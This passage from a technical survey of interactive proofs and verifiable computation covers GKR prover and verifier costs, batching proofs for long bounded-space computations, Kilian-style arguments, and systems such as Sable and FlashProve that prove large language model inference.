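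The verifier doesn't have to store the input either. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) describes a retailer that sends each transaction to a cloud service as it happens. The retailer draws its random numbers in advance, so it already knows the final point. For each entry, the retailer adds that entry's contribution to a running total for the extension at that point, which takes about log n multiplications. Afterwards it needs to keep only the point and the total, and must hide the point from the service until the protocol reaches it.

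When a circuit has more than one output, the prover sends them all, and the verifier computes the extension of this list at a random point. That value is the first claim, and the protocol continues as before. Thaler credits this step to Vu, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish.

### Why the wiring has to be regular

At the end of each layer's sum-check, the verifier needs the wiring predicates at one random point. In the example, it computed (1 − 4) · 5. If the wiring follows a simple rule, a big layer isn't much harder. In a tree of multiplications, gate z takes its inputs from gates 2z and 2z + 1 in the next layer. In binary, the labels of the two inputs are the label z with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. The extension of the wiring predicate is then

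(1 − b′) · c′ · Π_j [ z_j b_j c_j + (1 − z_j)(1 − b_j)(1 − c_j) ]

where b′ and c′ are the last bits of the labels b and c. Each factor in the product tests whether the three labels have the same bit in position j. For a layer of a million gates, there are only 20 such factors.

If the wiring follows no rule, the verifier has to read the whole list of gates, which takes about as long as running the circuit. Log-space uniformity rules this case out, but it doesn't by itself give the verifier a quick way to evaluate the wiring predicates. Goldwasser and colleagues first show that any computation that needs only logarithmic memory has a circuit whose wiring predicates the verifier can evaluate quickly, which gives a complete protocol for those computations. For any other log-space uniform circuit, working out which gates connect also needs only logarithmic memory. The verifier therefore asks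 the prover for the values of the wiring predicates, and the prover proves them with the first protocol.

For a circuit with no such description, the verifier can evaluate the wiring predicates before it receives the input, because the points at which it needs them depend only on its own random numbers. It draws those numbers, evaluates the predicates at those points in time polynomial in S, and stores the short list of results. Once the input arrives, it can check the output as quickly as for a uniform circuit.

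Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the verifier can use such a list only once, even if the next input is different, because the first run reveals the random numbers to the prover. Preparing the list takes at least as long as running the circuit, so for a single input the verifier's only gain is doing the work earlier.

Two later methods spread this work over many inputs. Vu and colleagues check many runs of one circuit together, using the same random points for all of them. Thaler's 2013 paper treats the runs as one large circuit made of identical copies that don't interact. Every copy has the same wiring, so the verifier has to prepare for only one, however many there are. For example, a circuit that counts how many people in a database have a certain property applies the same test to each person, even if the wiring within that test is complicated.

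### How the prover became fast

A prover whose running time is polynomial in S can still be far too slow. In the form Goldwasser and colleagues used, each layer's sum runs over triples of gates, one in that layer and two in the next. A prover that adds up all the terms needs about S³ steps, which is 10^18 for a circuit with a million gates.

Cormode and colleagues reduced the prover's running time to about S log S, where S is the number of gates in the circuit. Each gate has only one pair of inputs, so nearly all the terms in the sum are zero. In each round of the sum-check, every gate contributes to a single term, so the prover can go through the list of gates once instead of going through every possible triple of a gate and two inputs. They also built the first working implementation of the protocol, though the prover remained the bottleneck.

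Thaler, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs*, moved the prover to a graphics processor (GPU), which can do many small calculations at once. The circuit's layers helped because each sum-check involves only two of them, so the GPU never has to work on the whole circuit at once. The prover ran 40 to 120 times faster than the earlier program, and the verifier, already quick, became about 100 times faster. Producing an answer with a proof still took 100 to 500 times as long as computing the answer with an ordinary sequential program.

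Thaler's 2013 paper removed the factor log S for circuits with regular wiring. It uses the shorter layer equation, which sums over single gates, like the one for the input layer of the example. The prover can then halve its tables after each round, as in the sum-check shortcut described earlier. With the older equation, the terms outnumber the gates until late in the sum-check, and until then the prover has to go through every gate again in each round.

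Thaler tested this on a circuit with about 2^28 gates that multiplies two 512-by-512 matrices:

| Task | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Prover, earlier S log S method | 9,759 |
| Prover, 2013 method, ordinary processor | 37.85 |
| Prover, 2013 method, GPU | 1.29 |
| Running the circuit without a proof | 6.07 |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication, no circuit | 1.53 |
| Verifier | 0.10 |

The GPU's time excludes running the circuit, which Thaler did on an ordinary processor. Even so, an honest prover's time fell from more than two and a half hours to well under a minute. Excluding the product matrix, the messages totaled 5.48 kilobytes over 236 rounds, compared with about 18 kilobytes over 767 rounds for the earlier method.

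These figures depend on how well a problem suits addition and multiplication. Thaler's other test counted the nonzero entries in a list of about a million numbers. An ordinary program does this in less than a hundredth of a second. The circuit has no gate that tests for zero, so it raises each entry to the power 2^61 − 2, which gives 1 for every nonzero element of the field. The prover took 17 seconds, which is about nine times as long as running the circuit but more than 1,700 times as long as the ordinary program. Most of that slowdown comes from expressing the problem as a circuit, so a faster version of GKR can't remove it.

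The remaining restriction on the prover was that the circuit's wiring had to be regular. *Libra* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction with a GKR prover whose running time is proportional to the size of the circuit, whatever its wiring. The system also hides secret inputs from the verifier, which requires a one-time setup by a trusted party. Proof length and verification time are both of order D · log S, but only for log-space uniform circuits, so irregular wiring can still slow the verifier.

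Memory is also a limit, and Thaler's GPU ran out of it on matrices larger than 512 by 512. More recent work on proof systems has tried to reduce memory use without giving up speed. *Hobbit* (2025), for example, describes an argument system whose prover needs much less memory but still takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

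## Which computations can be delegated in this way?

GKR's verifier does some work for every layer of the circuit, so it saves time only if the circuit has far fewer layers than gates. Many computations don't meet this condition, such as a program that starts with a number and repeatedly squares it and adds 1, modulo 97. Each step needs the previous result and adds two layers, so a billion steps take two billion layers. Working through all of them would save the verifier no time over running the program itself.

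Some problems need no circuit, because an ordinary computer can find a witness that is much quicker to check than to find. One of Goldreich's examples is perfect matching, which means pairing off all the points of a network along its links. The verifier can check a proposed pairing in a single pass. For maximum flow, the prover sends a flow and a bottleneck of the same capacity, which shows that no larger flow is possible. For a long program without such a witness, the prover has to prove something about the run itself.

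### Splitting a long run

Between two steps, a machine is fully described by its memory, its internal state and the place where it is reading the input. Theorists call this description a *configuration*. If the machine uses s bits of memory, a configuration takes about s bits, however long the machine has been running. (The papers write S for memory, the letter used earlier for circuit size.) The prover's claim is then that T steps lead from one given configuration to another. In the example a configuration is a single number, and eight steps lead from 3 to 95:

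3 → 10 → 4 → 17 → 96 → 2 → 5 → 26 → 95

Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, starts from a simple protocol. The prover sends the configuration at the midpoint, here 96, and the verifier picks one half of the run at random. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about log T rounds only one step is left, which the verifier checks itself. The honest prover does little work beyond running the program.

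The protocol rarely catches a cheating prover. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the program ends at 90. It can send the correct midpoint, 96, and then, if the verifier keeps choosing the later half, the correct values 5 and 26. Only the step from 26 to 90 is wrong, and the verifier reaches it with probability 1/8. With T steps the probability is 1/T, so the verifier would need about T repetitions to have a good chance of catching the error, which saves no work compared with running the program itself.

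The verifier could instead ask for several intermediate configurations and check every piece between them. But checking k pieces of T/k steps each takes as much work as checking the whole run, so this helps only if checking k claims together takes less work than checking them one by one. Goldreich calls this *batch verification* and points out that the 1990 protocols for PSPACE already allow it. A machine can check k claims one after another in the same memory, so it needs only about log k extra bits to keep count. If the verifier's time for one claim is proportional to s⁴, its time for k claims is proportional to (s + log k)⁴. But the provers in those protocols are impractically slow, and the hard part is batching claims with a fast prover.

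### How batching works

If 100 out of 1,000 claims are false, a random sample of 50 will include a false one more than 99% of the time. If only one claim is false, the same sample will miss it 95% of the time, so a cheating prover will prefer to falsify only one. A batching protocol therefore has to turn one false claim into many inconsistencies before it samples.

In *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, Chen and colleagues do this with a protocol called Batch(T, k), which checks k claims about runs of T steps. Picture a table with one row per claim, in which each row lists the configurations after every T/λ steps. If λ is 4, the row for the example is 3, 4, 96, 5, 95. The verifier can't afford to read the whole table, so the two parties proceed as follows:

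1. The prover sends a short checksum of each column.
2. They run Batch(T/λ, kλ) on the shorter claims between neighbouring entries.
3. They run a *proof of proximity*, which leaves about k/d rows and a test that those rows must pass.
4. They run Batch(T, k/d) on the remaining rows and include the test.

The number d sets how many wrong rows the checksums can handle. Each checksum consists of 2d numbers, chosen so that two different columns never have the same checksum if each differs from the true column in at most d places. For d = 1, the two numbers can be the sum of the entries and the sum after multiplying each entry by its row number. Suppose the true column is 4, 17, 96. Modulo 97, its checksum is 20 and 35. If the prover sends 23 and 41 instead, the only column with that checksum and at most one wrong entry is 4, 20, 96.

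If a cheating prover sends a false checksum, therefore, either every table that fits its checksums differs from the true table in more than d rows, or the checksums commit it to a single false table that differs from the true one in at most d rows.

Step 2 deals with the false table that is close to the true one. Its first and last columns match the original claims, at least one of which is false. A chain of correct pieces can't lead from the right start to a wrong end, so at least one of the table's pieces must be false too. The verifier can run Batch on these pieces without the table. Just as GKR ends with a claim about one point of the input's extension, Batch ends with a test on the table. The false table will almost certainly fail this test, and then no table within d rows of the true one both fits the checksums and passes the test.

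An interactive proof of proximity is for a verifier that can read only a small part of a long input. The verifier may accept an input that is nearly right, but with high probability it rejects any input that would need many changes to be right. Because the first two steps have ruled out every table close to the true one, the proof of proximity in step 3 very probably ends with a test that the true rows fail. Step 4 then checks those rows.

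Batch calls itself until each claim covers only a few steps or only a few claims remain. If each claim covers only a few steps, a shallow circuit can check them all, and the prover and verifier run GKR on that circuit. If only a few claims remain, the prover can send the table in full and continue with shorter pieces.

Each call can lead to two more, but with d = λ and T = λ^ρ, Chen and colleagues bound the number of calls by roughly the ρth Catalan number, which is less than 4^ρ. A larger λ means fewer levels, but longer checksums and more work at each level. They choose λ = 2^√(log T), which gives √(log T) levels. For a run of 2^100 steps, λ is 1,024, there are 10 levels, and the 10th Catalan number is 16,796. The verifier's total time is about s² · 2^O(√(log T)).

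This result is about growth rates, and the constants are large. For a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ with a million claims, the proof's conditions require d to be at least about 38,000. Step 3 then cuts the million rows to at most about 25,000, but every column needs a checksum of about 76,000 numbers.

### Ten years of results

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum built the first protocol of this kind in 2016. It handles polynomial-time computations that use less than about √n bits of memory on an n-bit input, or about a thousand bits for a million-bit input. The prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier runs in nearly linear time, and the number of rounds is fixed. Goldreich explains that this result neither includes GKR nor follows from it, because nobody knows how to turn every small-memory algorithm into a shallow circuit of reasonable size, or the other way round. The known conversion to a shallow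 circuit makes the circuit's size exponential in the amount of memory, so it works well only when the memory is logarithmic in n.

The 2016 protocol also covers some computations that take more than polynomial time, provided they use only polynomial memory. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended this range after almost ten years without progress, and Chen and colleagues extended it again in June 2026. The last column below leaves out the constants in the exponents and, for the 2016 result, sets δ to 0.1 for illustration.

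| Result | Longest running time with a polynomial-time verifier | Steps for n of about a million |
|---|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016 | n^((log n)^δ), for some small δ | 2^27 |
| Berger and colleagues, 2025 | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) | 2^43 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | n^O(log n) | 2^400 |

The limit in the last row comes from the general bound on the verifier's time, which is polynomial in s and 2^√(log T). If T is n^(log n), then log T is (log n)², its square root is log n, and 2^(log n) is n. Rothblum independently reached a similar bound, s · 2^O(√(log T)).

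The two earlier protocols batch interactive proofs rather than the computations themselves. They run k proofs side by side with the same random questions, and the prover sends checksums of its k answers. This requires the proofs to be *unambiguous*: at each point, at most one answer leaves the prover a good chance of success. Sum-check has this property. In the 2016 protocol, the communication grew at least in proportion to k. Berger and colleagues reduced this overhead to a factor of the number of rounds times a power of log k.

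Without uniqueness, a checksum would not commit the prover to anything definite. This is an obstacle for NP, where a true statement can have many witnesses. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 result that an equally efficient batch proof for a problem in NP would yield a proof that hides which witness the prover used, even from an observer with unlimited computing power. It seems unlikely that every problem in NP has such a proof. Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulty because a deterministic machine's starting configuration determines all the later ones.

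### Two meanings of "doubly-efficient"

Goldreich's survey and *How to Avoid Debate* by Chen and colleagues use the strict definition, in which the honest prover runs in time polynomial in n, the length of the input. The papers on long computations instead call a proof doubly-efficient if the honest prover takes time polynomial in T and the verifier takes much less than T.

For a computation that takes polynomial time, both definitions require a polynomial-time prover. For longer computations, only the strict one does. If n is 1,024 and T is n^(log n), the computation takes 2^100 steps, which is more than any computer could perform, and an honest prover that has to carry it out needs at least as many. The June 2026 theorem shows that the prover's time for such a computation can be kept to at most a fixed power of T, but it doesn't make the computation itself any faster. Strictly doubly-efficient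 proofs exist only for questions in BPP, but under the looser definition even an exhaustive search can qualify, with a prover that takes at least as long as the search.

### What arguments can add

The memory a computation needs limits how fast its verifier can be, whatever proof is used. One can compute the best possible prover's chance of success in a protocol by going through all the conversations one at a time and reusing the same memory, which takes an amount of memory polynomial in the verifier's running time. So if a computation needs about as much memory as it takes steps, no proof lets a much faster verifier check it. Kalai (2018) concludes in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* that delegating every kind of computation requires giving up soundness against unlimited provers and using arguments.

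Joe Kilian's 1992 argument system starts from a *probabilistically checkable proof*. This is a written proof in a special format that lets a verifier read only three randomly chosen bits and still have a fixed chance of noticing that the statement is false. Repeating the check improves the odds. The trouble is that the proof is longer than the computation, so the verifier can't even receive it. Kilian's protocol needs four messages:

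1. The verifier sends a *collision-resistant hash function*, which turns long data into a short string and for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.
2. The prover writes out the whole proof, hashes its pieces in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short string is left. It sends that string as a commitment.
3. The verifier sends random positions in the proof.
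4. The prover sends the bits at those positions, with the hashes that connect them to the commitment.

For a proof with 2^40 pieces, about 40 hashes connect each piece to the commitment. To change a piece after seeing the positions, a prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

In Kilian's system, the length of the messages depends only on log T and a security parameter, which sets how hard the hash function is to break. Arguments with such short messages are called *succinct*. The length doesn't depend on how much memory the computation uses, so the system covers every polynomial-time computation. It also covers statements in NP if the prover already has a witness. For example, a prover that knows a solution to a huge system of equations can show that one exists without sending it, but the protocol doesn't help the prover find one.

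In 1994 Silvio Micali reduced the exchange to a single message by having the prover derive the positions from a hash, much as in the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The security analysis treats the hash function's outputs as truly random. Kalai notes that this assumption can mislead, because researchers have constructed schemes that are secure under it but insecure with any real hash function. Many later non-interactive systems avoid treating the hash as random by relying on *knowledge assumptions*, which restrict how an attacker can compute. Kalai describes these as very strong and non-standard.

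Cryptographers found a way to delegate deterministic polynomial-time computations under more standard assumptions. The method starts from proofs in which the verifier compares answers from several provers who can't talk to each other. To do this with one prover, the verifier encrypts each question under a different key, and the prover computes the answers without decrypting the questions.

This can fail, though it looked secure. The encryption stops an answer from revealing anything about the other questions, but the answer can still depend on them. Kalai explains how the wider range of cheating strategies this allows is connected to *no-signaling* strategies from quantum physics. Cryptographers obtained two-message arguments for everything in P by using multi-prover proofs that withstand such strategies.

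The protocol in Rothblum's 2026 paper assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptographers often regard this as the minimal assumption for their field. The verifier's time is (s + n) times a polynomial in log T and the security parameter, nearly as low as in the simple midpoint protocol. Compared with Kilian's system, the protocol takes more rounds, its verifier's time grows with the computation's memory use, and it can't handle NP statements with a witness.

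Goldreich shows that if a protocol is sound against bounded provers but not against unlimited ones, then BPP and PSPACE are different classes. Nearly everyone believes they are different, but nobody has proved it, so showing that such a protocol exists currently requires an assumption.

### What remains open

Goldreich asked in 2017 whether every computation with polynomial time and linear memory has a strictly doubly-efficient proof. The 2016 verifier's time grows with the square of the memory, so it is nearly linear only for memory up to about √n. Rothblum's unconditional bound grows only in proportion to the memory. For linear memory and polynomial time, the bound is n · 2^O(√(log n)), which is below n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once n is large enough. This appears to settle the question if "nearly linear" includes such functions, as Goldreich allows in discussing the 2016 result, but not if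 it means n times a power of log n.

Goldreich also asks about problems that have one fast algorithm and another that uses little memory, but perhaps no algorithm that is both fast and uses little memory. The batching protocols need a single algorithm with both properties, and nobody knows whether other proofs need one too.

The largest open question is whether every computation that uses polynomial memory has a proof with a poly(T)-time prover and a polynomial-time verifier. Such a computation can run for 2^n steps. Under the June 2026 bound, the verifier would then take about 2^√n steps, ignoring constants, which is 2^100 for n = 10,000. Rothblum writes that in no known unconditional protocol does verification time grow only as a power of log T. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October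 2026, and none of their titles is about this question.

Chen and colleagues explain why the approach used in 2016 and 2025 is unlikely to extend to much longer runs. Suppose each level of splitting shortens the run by a factor of n, so that a run of n^L steps needs L levels. Even if batching only doubles the communication at each level, the total grows by a factor of 2^L, which stays polynomial in n only while L is at most proportional to log n. To go beyond n^O(log n) steps, a batch of k proofs would have to use hardly more communication than one proof, which Chen and colleagues think would be hard to achieve. They see more promise in batching the computations directly, as their own protocol does.

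## What does a proof of neural network inference establish, and what does it cost?

Neural networks suit these protocols better than long step-by-step programs do. Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, has only 64 layers, and most of the work in each is multiplying large matrices, which sum-check can prove efficiently. Rounding numbers, taking exponentials and picking words at random fit less well, because a circuit that only adds and multiplies in a finite field has no gates for them.

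### The statement

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then either takes the token with the highest score, which is the *greedy* choice, or draws one at random, with high scores more likely. Solberg writes the claim that Sable proves as

y = F(W, x, r)

| Symbol | Meaning | What fixes it |
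|---|---|---|
| y | the reply | the server's claim |
| F | the exact procedure for running the model | published constants and tables |
| W | the weights | a public commitment |
| x | the prompt | the client |
| r | the sampling seed | a hash that includes a random number from the client |

If the server could choose r, it could try seeds until one gave a favorable reply. Including the client's number in the hash prevents this, but the server can still refuse to answer in case the client tries again with a new number. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

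F also includes the rule for when a reply ends. Without it, the first half of a correct reply would also count as correct, and a server could save money by cutting replies short.

The model generates its reply one token at a time, but the prover starts after the reply is complete. The prover can run the network once over the prompt and reply together, and prove that F outputs each token of the reply at its position. For a prompt of 3,000 tokens and a reply of 1,097, this single pass covers 4,096 positions, because the network doesn't need to process the last token.

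### Replacing floating point with whole numbers

Servers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying answers to the same prompt even when set to always pick the highest-scoring token. A tiny difference in scores can change one token, which then affects everything after it.

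Sable's F avoids this by using only whole numbers. Each weight is a whole number from −127 to 127 times a power of two, and the weights in a column of the matrix usually share the same power of two. The inputs to a matrix product have the same form, with one power of two per row. Because the powers of two are shared, the server can add up the whole-number products exactly and apply the powers of two afterwards. The one-line network from the beginning, max(0, 2x + 1), works the same way if its input, constant and output are measured in quarters. The input 0.75 becomes 3 and the constant 1 becomes 4, so the sum is 2 · 3 + 4 = 10 quarters, or 2.5.

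Applying a scale usually means dividing by a power of two and rounding. Division in a finite field doesn't round, so the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder. To divide 50 by 8 and round down, it supplies the quotient 6 and the remainder 2, and the proof must show that 50 = 8 · 6 + 2 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 7.

This test isn't enough in a small field. The quotient 18 and the remainder 3 also pass it modulo 97, because 8 · 18 + 3 = 147, which is 50 modulo 97. A cheating prover could therefore claim that 50 divided by 8 is 18. To prevent this, the proof must also show that the quotient is at most 11. Then 8 times the quotient plus the remainder is at most 95, so it can't wrap around the field.

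Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements. Solberg chose a small field because each element fits in one machine word, which makes the arithmetic fast, but the intermediate values of a large network come close to the field's size. For example, a sum of 32,768 products, each at most 127², can reach 529 million. Solberg gives limits for every step and proves that, within those limits, an equation holds in the field exactly when it holds for whole numbers. Some earlier systems use fields so large that no intermediate value can wrap around, but their arithmetic is slower.

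A proof involves billions of such equations, too many for the verifier to check one at a time. The prover writes each equation as an expression that should equal zero, and the verifier picks random weights for the expressions. A sum-check then proves that the weighted total is zero. If any expression isn't zero, the total almost certainly isn't either.

### Matrix products and tables

One matrix product in Qwen2.5-32B multiplies 4,096 rows of 5,120 numbers by a weight matrix with 27,648 columns, which takes about 580 billion multiplications. Once the product is known, the sum-check described earlier adds work roughly proportional to the size of the two input matrices, which together have about 160 million entries. Matrix products are the largest part of running the network, so that part takes relatively little extra work to prove.

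For steps that aren't sums or products, the prover uses tables. The one-line network replaces negative numbers with zero, so its table pairs each possible value v with max(0, v). The prover shows that the pair (10, 10) is in the table.

In the part of the network called attention, each token has a score for every earlier token and for itself. *Softmax* turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Sable first subtracts each score from the highest one, then looks up the exponential of minus the gap in a table whose entries run from 0 to 1,024. Suppose the exact exponentials for three tokens are 1, 0.5 and 0.0001. The table gives 1,024, 512 and 0, which add up to 1,536. Sable then divides by 1,536 using a table of reciprocals, which gives weights of about 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The third token's small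 weight has been rounded to zero.

The prover has to show that every value it looked up really is in the table. Take a table with the entries 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a prover that looks up 2, 2 and 3. It states how often it used each entry, and the verifier tests the equation

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)

at a random Z. The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table entry, multiplied by the stated count. If the prover had used 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts on the right could match it for more than a few values of Z. The prover has to commit to its counts before it sees Z. For a table of pairs, the verifier also draws a random β, and both sides use input + β · output in place of each pair.

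Cryptographers call this method LogUp, and Sable combines it with GKR. The sum of n₀/q₀ and n₁/q₁ is (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁), and computing its numerator and denominator takes only additions and multiplications. A tree-shaped circuit can therefore add all the fractions, two at a time, and GKR can prove the result.

Wrapping is a danger here too. If a prover working modulo 97 looked up the forbidden value 5 exactly 97 times, it would add 97/(Z − 5), which is zero, to the left side. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens, Sable's prover makes about 700 billion lookups in a field of 2.1 billion elements, so it splits them into groups of at most about a billion and counts each group separately.

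### Fixing the weights

GKR leaves the verifier to check a claim about the input's extension at a random point. Here the input includes 32 billion weights, which the verifier may not have and wouldn't want to read. The prover therefore commits to the weights in advance, then proves that the claimed value of their extension at that point is consistent with the commitment.

Sable encodes the weights before hashing them in pairs, the hashing method used in Kilian's protocol. Without the encoding, a verifier that opens a few positions would almost certainly miss a single changed weight. Sable treats a list of n weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and writes down the polynomial's values at 2n points. Two different polynomials of degree below n agree at fewer than n points, so changing one weight changes more than half of the values. The prover then repeatedly halves the list of values,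 using a fresh random number each time, until one value remains, which is the value of the extension. The verifier checks at random positions that each shorter list follows from the one before.

Each Sable proof reveals the entries at 153 random places in every encoded column of weights. Any half of the entries in an encoded column are enough to work out the whole column. Solberg calculates that somebody who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out every weight in the model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. A company that wants to keep its weights secret needs a *zero-knowledge* proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

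### Keeping the approximate arithmetic

Another approach is to leave the network's arithmetic approximate and change the protocol. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe a version of GKR for circuits over the complex numbers in which both the prover and the verifier round. The statement is that a claimed output y is close to the exact output C(x), and it comes with two tolerances, Δ₀ and a larger Δ:

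- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier accepts an honest prover.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

For an error between the two, the theorem promises nothing.

Ordinary sum-check doesn't work on rounded numbers, because the verifier has to accept small errors and a cheating prover can turn a large error into a small one. Suppose the prover's claimed total is too high by 1. In the first round it sends the honest polynomial plus 1/2. The values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total, and whatever number the verifier draws, the next claim is too high by only 1/2. If the prover does the same in each of 40 rounds, the final error is about one trillionth. Finite fields don't have this problem because their elements have no size, so no error is smaller than another.

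Das and colleagues set the tolerance of each check by working backwards from the input layer, so that an output error above Δ very probably leaves a detectable error at the end. GKR merges two claims into one using a random point on a line, but that point can fall outside the unit circle (the complex numbers of size 1), where Das and colleagues' error bounds no longer hold. They instead label the gates with points on the circle and combine the two claims with a random multiplier that is also on the circle.

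The resulting protocol is a proof in the strict sense, and once the prover has the gate values, it computes its messages in about S log S operations. However, the number of digits that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows in proportion to the circuit's depth, up to a logarithmic factor. They prove theorems but report no timings. Their circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so softmax would need a polynomial approximation. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a proof that the scores are approximately right doesn't establish which token the model should have picked.

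### Speed, size and price

All the systems that can prove a large language model's output today use exact arithmetic or check only samples. The first systems for proving neural network inference handled much smaller networks. According to Solberg, zkCNN (2021) used sum-check and ideas from GKR to prove the outputs of image-recognition networks, and zkLLM (2024) combined sum-check with table lookups to prove the outputs of language models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking just under fifteen minutes per inference. Other early systems, such as ZKML, translated the network into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. The newer DeepProve uses sum-check and LogUp with GKR, and its project page, *deep prove*, lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models.

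In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, a change users can't reliably detect from the replies. FlashProve replaces the network with an integer function and tables. Solberg and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describe its core as an *interactive oracle proof*, in which the prover commits to long encoded messages and the verifier reads a few places in each. Neither source describes FlashProve as a form of GKR.

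The Sable column below is for one 4,096-token sequence. The FlashProve column combines Solberg's description with figures from Razzaq and from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token |
| Hardware for the prover | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | one H100 GPU |
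| Proving speed | 92.5 seconds, or 44 tokens per second | about 111 tokens per second |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |

The two overheads have different baselines. Solberg compares Sable's prover with a program that runs the same integer model. Anthropic compares FlashProve, per GPU, with vLLM, a widely used serving program. In that comparison, vLLM runs a floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s.

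At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Proving four such sequences together takes 253 seconds, or 63 seconds each. Proving the same number of tokens in a single sequence of 16,384 takes 398 seconds, because every token attends to all earlier ones and attention grows to about half of the work. The same prover takes 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B and 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Maverick are both *mixtures of experts*, networks that use only some of their weights for each token.

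FlashProve reaches 111 tokens per second only when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. It proves a single request at 17 tokens per second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token.

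These speeds count the tokens the network reads. By default, a FlashProve proof certifies only one output token, the greedy choice after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. Unlike Sable, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or whether the server cut a reply short, so it accepts a truncated reply as valid.

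The provider also has to prepare FlashProve's weight commitment, which takes about 39 minutes. Because the commitment hides the weights, it can only be used in proofs for about 16 million requests. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### What the whole numbers cost in accuracy

A proof about F applies only to F, which can behave differently from the floating-point model it came from. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B makes a different greedy choice from the original at 13.7% of positions. Its *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Solberg traces about a third of that gap to computing the attention scores with 8-bit numbers. FlashProve's integer model differs from its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

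An integer model's token can differ from the original model's without being worse. The integer versions of the two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Anthropic hasn't reported scores on such tests for FlashProve's integer model.

Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that if a company serves the floating-point model but proves an integer copy, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and an honest company will then have no valid proof to offer. If the proofs are supposed to hide the model's internal values, a missing proof can itself reveal something about them. Solberg's solution is for the server to run the integer function, so the service must use that function despite its lower accuracy. Even then, an intermediate value can occasionally fall outside its permitted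 range, which leaves F undefined and forces the honest prover to stop.

### Checking a sample of the work

FlashProve-Next is Song's system and is independent of Anthropic's, despite the name. It lets the company serve its usual floating-point model and record the intermediate values. The company commits to its weights and to a limit on the rounding error of each kind of operation. After the reply, a hash selects random blocks of the computation, and the prover shows that each selected block's output is within the limit, given that block's recorded inputs. Every block starts from recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next.

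If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k random samples miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)^k. For σ = 1/2 and k = 105, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest company can discard a proof whose samples hit bad work and try again, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the chance that cheating succeeds to about 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws 105 samples from each of three separate pools, or 315 in total. If only a tenth of the work were bad, it would need 2,073 samples to catch it with the same probability.

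With the default threshold of one half, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways to save money would make much more of the computation wrong. Routing a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes essentially every block wrong. Still, the default statement is far weaker than y = F(W, x, r), and someone who cares about a single altered word in a reply can't rely on it.

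Proofs are still slow to produce, even with sampling. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B, producing a proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time. But the proof is only 8 MiB long and takes about 10 milliseconds to check.

### Why these are arguments

Unlike sum-check and GKR, which are proofs in the strict sense, Sable and FlashProve are arguments. They rely on hash functions to make their commitments, as Kilian's system does, and to replace the verifier's random messages, so the provider can send a single file that anyone can check later.

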